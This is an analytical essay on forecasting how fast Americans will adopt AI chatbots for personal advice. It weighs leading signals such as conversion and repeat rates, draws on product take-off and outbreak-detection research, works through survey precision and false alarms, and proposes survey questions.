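Two especially informative signals would be whether people who have used chatbots for over a year increasingly ask them for personal advice, and whether people who ask once ask again. Nobody seems to publish either regularly. OpenAI's 2026 data show ChatGPT spreading to older people and poorer countries, but they cover use for any purpose, so they are weak evidence about advice.

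### What makes a signal useful

A useful signal changes before adoption does, differs between scenarios, and can be measured the same way each time. The signals should distinguish three scenarios for American adults. In a plateau, the share who have ever asked AI for advice stays near today's 27%. With steady growth, it reaches about 37% by early 2030. With rapid conversion, it reaches 45% or more, largely because people who already use chatbots start asking them for advice.

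Suppose a forecaster gives a plateau a probability of 25%, steady growth 50% and rapid conversion 25%. A year later, the conversion rate among long-standing users has risen by 4 points. She thinks the chance of such a rise was 5% in a plateau, 15% with steady growth and 60% with rapid conversion. To update, she multiplies each scenario's probability by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of a plateau falls to 5%, the probability of steady growth falls to 32%, and the probability of rapid conversion rises to 63%.

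Now suppose she learns instead that ChatGPT has 1.5 billion weekly users, which she thinks had a 50% chance of happening in a plateau and a 70% chance in each of the other two scenarios. Her probabilities become 19%, 54% and 27%, almost the same as before. The inputs are invented, but they show how a widely reported number can be nearly useless for this forecast.

### When new products take off

One early signal that marketing researchers have studied closely is the take-off in a new product's sales. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) proposed that a product takes off in the first year its sales growth crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher when sales are small, because a large percentage rise from a tiny base means little. This rule correctly identified the take-off in more than 90% of the product categories they studied, all of them household durables.

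Products launched before the Second World War took 18 years on average to take off, and the 16 categories launched after it took six. When the later products took off, their price had fallen to 63% of its level at launch. Golder and Tellis also built a model that estimates a product's chance of taking off in a given year if it hasn't already. Its forecasts were off by 1.9 years on average when made at launch, and by 1.2 years when made one year ahead. That was much better than assuming six years for every product, but 1.2 years is still a large error for a forecast made only one year ahead.

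Price and penetration were strongly associated with take-off, but Golder and Tellis caution that they may not be independent causes. Rising sales can push prices down, for example. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* disputes the emphasis on price, arguing that the first versions of a product are primitive and that sales take off as new firms enter and quality improves.

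The second account suits chatbots better, since ChatGPT has been free from the start. But neither account can still predict the take-off of AI advice, because adoption, at 27% of adults, is already far past the 1.7% at which the post-war products typically took off. The research is more relevant to reliance, which may still be rare. The idea behind the threshold also helps in interpreting other signals, because growth from a very small base can look dramatic without meaning much.

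### Friends as early sensors

Another approach is to watch people who are likely to be reached early. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tried this during a flu outbreak at Harvard College. They relied on the fact that a person's friends tend to have more friends than the person does, because popular people appear on more people's lists. If the average number of friends is μ and the variance is σ², the friends of randomly chosen people have an average of

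μ + σ²/μ

friends. In a town where half the people have 5 friends and half have 15, the average is 10 and the variance is 25, so the average friend has 12.5. Researchers can therefore find well-connected people without mapping the whole network.

The study followed 744 students from September to December 2009. Of these, 319 were a random sample, and the other 425 were people they had named as friends. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, the outbreak occurred 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random sample (95% confidence interval, 9.9 to 16.6 days). In an analysis that used only the data available up to each day, the friends' lead was statistically significant by day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak.

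The lead was much shorter, 3.2 days, when students reported their own symptoms. This matters because a survey about AI advice would also rely on self-reports. Medical staff diagnosed only 8% of the sample, or about 60 students, so the signal on day 16 must have rested on very few cases. Asking students how popular they were didn't identify people who caught flu early, so it was still necessary to ask others to name them.

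*Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on six months of Twitter data from 2009, covering 40 million users. The study compared random samples of 50,000 users with equal numbers of accounts that those users followed. Across 32 widely used hashtags, the followed accounts adopted the hashtag 7.1 days earlier on average, and they were earlier for 30 of them.

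The lead was less dependable in a second test, on 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study and became popular. The followed accounts were ahead in about 80% of trials, and their lead ranged from zero to 20 days. They also posted nearly three times as often as the random users, which alone would make them earlier. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the times of the posts and measured the lead that remained. For about 65% of the hashtags, the real lead was outside the range that shuffling produced.

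This comparison can also help show how something spreads. Well-connected people should get a hashtag first if it passes from person to person, but not if everyone hears about it from the news. A pollster could ask a random sample about AI advice, have each person name two or three friends, and then ask those friends the same questions. A widening gap between the groups would suggest that people are picking up the habit from each other.

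Earlier adoption among the friends wouldn't be proof, because sociable people may also be younger or keener on new technology. The flu study also doesn't show how much warning to expect for a habit that spreads over years. If people rarely mention that they ask a chatbot for advice, the friends might not adopt the habit any earlier than others.

### The failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from searches, shows the risk of relying on a convenient substitute for the thing being measured. Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with official data on flu-like illness and combined the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance. Early reports put its accuracy at 97%, but it overestimated flu between 2011 and 2013, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

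News coverage is one explanation, since healthy people also search for flu when it is in the headlines. Google was also changing its search engine during those years, and suggested searches could increase the number of flu-related queries even if no more people were ill. The original method also risked picking searches that matched past flu seasons by coincidence, or because they are popular in winter, since it had 50 million to choose from.

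Health officials could discover the error in Google Flu Trends because doctors' records provided an independent measure. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the search data with ten years of public health surveillance. AI advice has no reliable independent measure, so if searches such as "ask ChatGPT about my marriage" spiked, it would be hard to tell whether more people were seeking advice or a television documentary had prompted the searches.

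### The latest readings

The most direct signal is the conversion rate, the share of chatbot users who use one for advice. In February 2026, 42% of American chatbot users got medical advice from a chatbot and 20% used one for emotional support or advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues. One reading of each figure can't show a trend. Newcomers can also pull down the overall rate, so a separate figure for people with more than a year's experience using chatbots would be better.

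The plans of people who don't yet use chatbots are one of the few forward-looking signals of assistant use. In the same survey, 5% of non-users said they were highly likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and another 16% said somewhat likely. If both groups did and no current user stopped, use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults by February 2027. If only the first group did, it would reach about 52%. People are poor at predicting their own habits, but if these percentages fell sharply while half the country still didn't use chatbots, that would be an early sign of a ceiling on adoption.

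There seems to be no published figure for how often people return to AI for advice. OpenAI reported a rise in messages per user, but that figure covers every kind of message and leaves out people who sent none in the 28 days after creating an account. It can't show whether someone who asked about a rash in March came back with another problem in May.

The ratio of daily to occasional users is easier to measure. Among American chatbot users in February, 49% used one at least daily and 31% used one less often than several times a week, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. A rising ratio could mean that people are using chatbots more habitually, which matters because daily users are much more likely to seek personal advice. But the ratio would also rise if occasional users quit, and it would fall if many newcomers started using chatbots occasionally, so it is informative only alongside the total number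 of users.

### Age, education and region

Older and less educated people tend to adopt later, so growth among them would suggest that a habit is spreading beyond early enthusiasts. In February, 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. Income is a rough stand-in for education, and 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. One in five people under 30 used them for emotional support or advice, as did about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of older people.

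ChatGPT's users are getting older. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in the first quarter, although those under 35 still sent the most. According to OpenAI, the over-35s' share rose by about 5 percentage points in the year to August, and by more than 10 points in France and Czechia. Singapore was an exception.

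*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), an analysis for the marketing news site PPC Land, covers a longer series from OpenAI's October data. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people 65 and over tripled, but only from 0.9% to 2.7%. Practical guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1% of messages over the same period. If that broad category tracks personal advice at all, the increase doesn't suggest a rapid shift toward using AI for advice, although total messages also grew.

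Since July 2023, ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in relative terms in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each climbed nine places in the first quarter of 2026, and Japan climbed eight. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter.

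Country rankings are a poor guide to whether adoption is levelling off, because they only compare countries with each other. A country can rise in the rankings while its use falls, as long as use falls faster elsewhere. The number of messages per person would be much more informative. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data to compare countries and demographic groups, which could provide an outside check on overall use but not on how much people use AI for advice.

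Falling use of alternatives such as advice lines, health websites and forums would be strong evidence that people were replacing them with chatbots. But the decline would come late, because many people start by using a chatbot as a second opinion. Its cause would also be hard to establish. A health website can lose visitors because search engines now show answers at the top of the page, and an advice line can take fewer calls because its funding was cut.

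### What each scenario would look like

The table gives the expected direction of each signal over the next year or two. The entries are judgements, and several signals would move in similar ways in two of the three scenarios.

| Signal | Latest reading | Plateau | Steady growth | Rapid conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate among US chatbot users | 42% for medical advice, 20% for emotional support or advice | Flat or falling | Flat or slightly down, as newcomers ask less | Up by about 4 points a year |
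| First-time askers who ask again within three months | None | Falling | Stable | Rising |
| Daily users for each occasional user | 1.6 | Flat, or up if occasional users quit | Roughly flat | Rising while total use also grows |
| Older and lower-income adults | 23% of over-65s and 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots | Little further growth in advice use | Advice use grows in line with chatbot use | Advice use grows faster than chatbot use |
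| Spread across countries | Fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia | Advice use levels off in early markets and then in newer ones | New countries supply most of the growth | Advice use rises even where chatbots are already common |
| Non-users who expect to start within a year | 5% highly likely, 16% somewhat likely | Falling quickly | Falling slowly | Much the same as with steady growth |
| Use of human and online alternatives | None | No clear change | Small falls | Clear falls across several kinds of service |

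The signals in the first two rows best distinguish the scenarios. Non-users' plans can help detect a ceiling on chatbot use, but they are nearly useless for spotting rapid conversion, because that mostly involves people who already have an assistant.

### How large a change has to be

Suppose Pew repeats its February survey of 5,119 adults and the share who use chatbots for emotional support or advice has moved from 10%. If both surveys were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

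√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 5,119) = 0.0059

or 0.59 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% threshold of about 1.2 points. A rise from 10% to 11% could easily be chance.

Pew gives some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise and raises the threshold. Its stated margin of error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple random sample of the same size. Raising the threshold in the same proportion gives about 1.4 points.

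Even then, a true change of exactly 1.4 points would pass the test only about half the time, because chance would make the measured change smaller than that in half of all surveys. The true change would have to be about 1.9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The conversion rate is harder to track because it is measured only among the 2,605 chatbot users in the sample. A rate of 42% would have to change by about 3.1 points to pass the test. In the rapid scenario, the overall conversion rate might rise from 55% to 70% by early 2030, or about 4 points a year, so two surveys a year apart would probably detect the change. With steady growth, the rate might fall from 55% to 50%, which would take more than two years to detect.

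Interviewing the same people twice would make changes easier to detect, because fixed differences between people cancel out. If everyone answered both surveys and the correlation between their two answers was 0.6, the threshold for the 10% share would fall from 1.4 points to about 0.9. Pew already draws its samples from a standing panel, though not everyone in the panel takes every survey.

Watching many signals at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If seven independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. A forecaster should decide in advance which signals matter most and wait for a second reading before changing the forecast much.

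### False alarms

Some false alarms come from changes in the data rather than from chance. OpenAI's October release enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to 1 million and revised earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The 2025 study of ChatGPT messages put non-work use above 70% in June 2025. The new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026, up from 48.4% in July 2024. Combining the two would suggest a decline, even though non-work use rose over the new series as a whole. Similarly, *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports a smaller rise in information-seeking than OpenAI's earlier data showed.

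OpenAI adds random noise to every figure to protect users' privacy and withholds figures based on 100 or fewer weighted messages. A sudden jump among older users in a small country may therefore be noise, and a missing figure doesn't mean nobody there uses ChatGPT.

Product launches can distort a topic's share of messages in either direction. For example, multimedia's share rose after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026. Suppose people send 100 messages, 28 of them asking for practical guidance, and a launch leads them to send 10 more for images. The guidance share falls from 28% to about 25%, even though people ask for the same amount of guidance. Counting the people who ask for advice avoids this problem.

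Making a chatbot the default can inflate advice use as well as user counts like Meta AI's. If a phone maker replaces its search box with a chatbot, some people will ask it about their health because they used to type those questions into the box. This could become a lasting habit, but usage in the launch month can't show whether it will. The share of these people who still ask six months later would be better evidence.

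Reworded questions are easier to adjust for. When Pew changed its question about chatbot use, it could have asked a random half of the sample the old version. Later researchers could then have compared the two halves' answers to estimate the effect of the new wording and adjust for it.

ChatGPT's figures for practical guidance include tutoring, so they vary with the school year. A rise between July and September may come from homework, so comparing each September with the previous one is safer. Survey results can also vary by season, because people may ask more about money when taxes are due and more about health in winter. Polls taken in February and June could therefore differ even if overall use of AI for advice hasn't grown.

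### Questions that would fill the gaps

Five survey questions would cover most of what is missing. A pollster could put them to the same panel every February and August, without changing the wording:

1. In the past 30 days, have you asked an AI chatbot what you should do about a decision or problem in your own life?
2. How many separate decisions or problems did you ask about, and were they about health, work, money, relationships or something else?
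3. Thinking of the most recent one, did you do what the chatbot suggested?
4. Whom or what else did you consult about it?
5. If you have asked a chatbot for such advice before but not in the past 30 days, why not?

The first two questions measure current and repeated use, and the third roughly measures reliance. The fourth shows whether chatbots are replacing other sources of advice or adding to them. The fifth separates people who had no problem to discuss from people who were disappointed. Asking when people first used a chatbot would also let the pollster report conversion separately for newcomers and long-standing users.

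AI companies could answer some of these questions more precisely. The most useful statistics would be:

- the share of monthly users who ask for personal advice at least once
- the share of first-time askers who ask about a different problem within 90 days
- both figures by age group, country and the month in which users signed up.

OpenAI already has much of what it would need to track how many people ask ChatGPT for life advice. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes OpenAI's data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, but the company publishes nothing as detailed about people's personal lives. It would need to count users instead of messages and distinguish requests for advice from other requests. Whenever it changed its method, it could publish results from both the old and new versions for a few months, so that readers wouldn't mistake the change in method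 for a change in people's habits.
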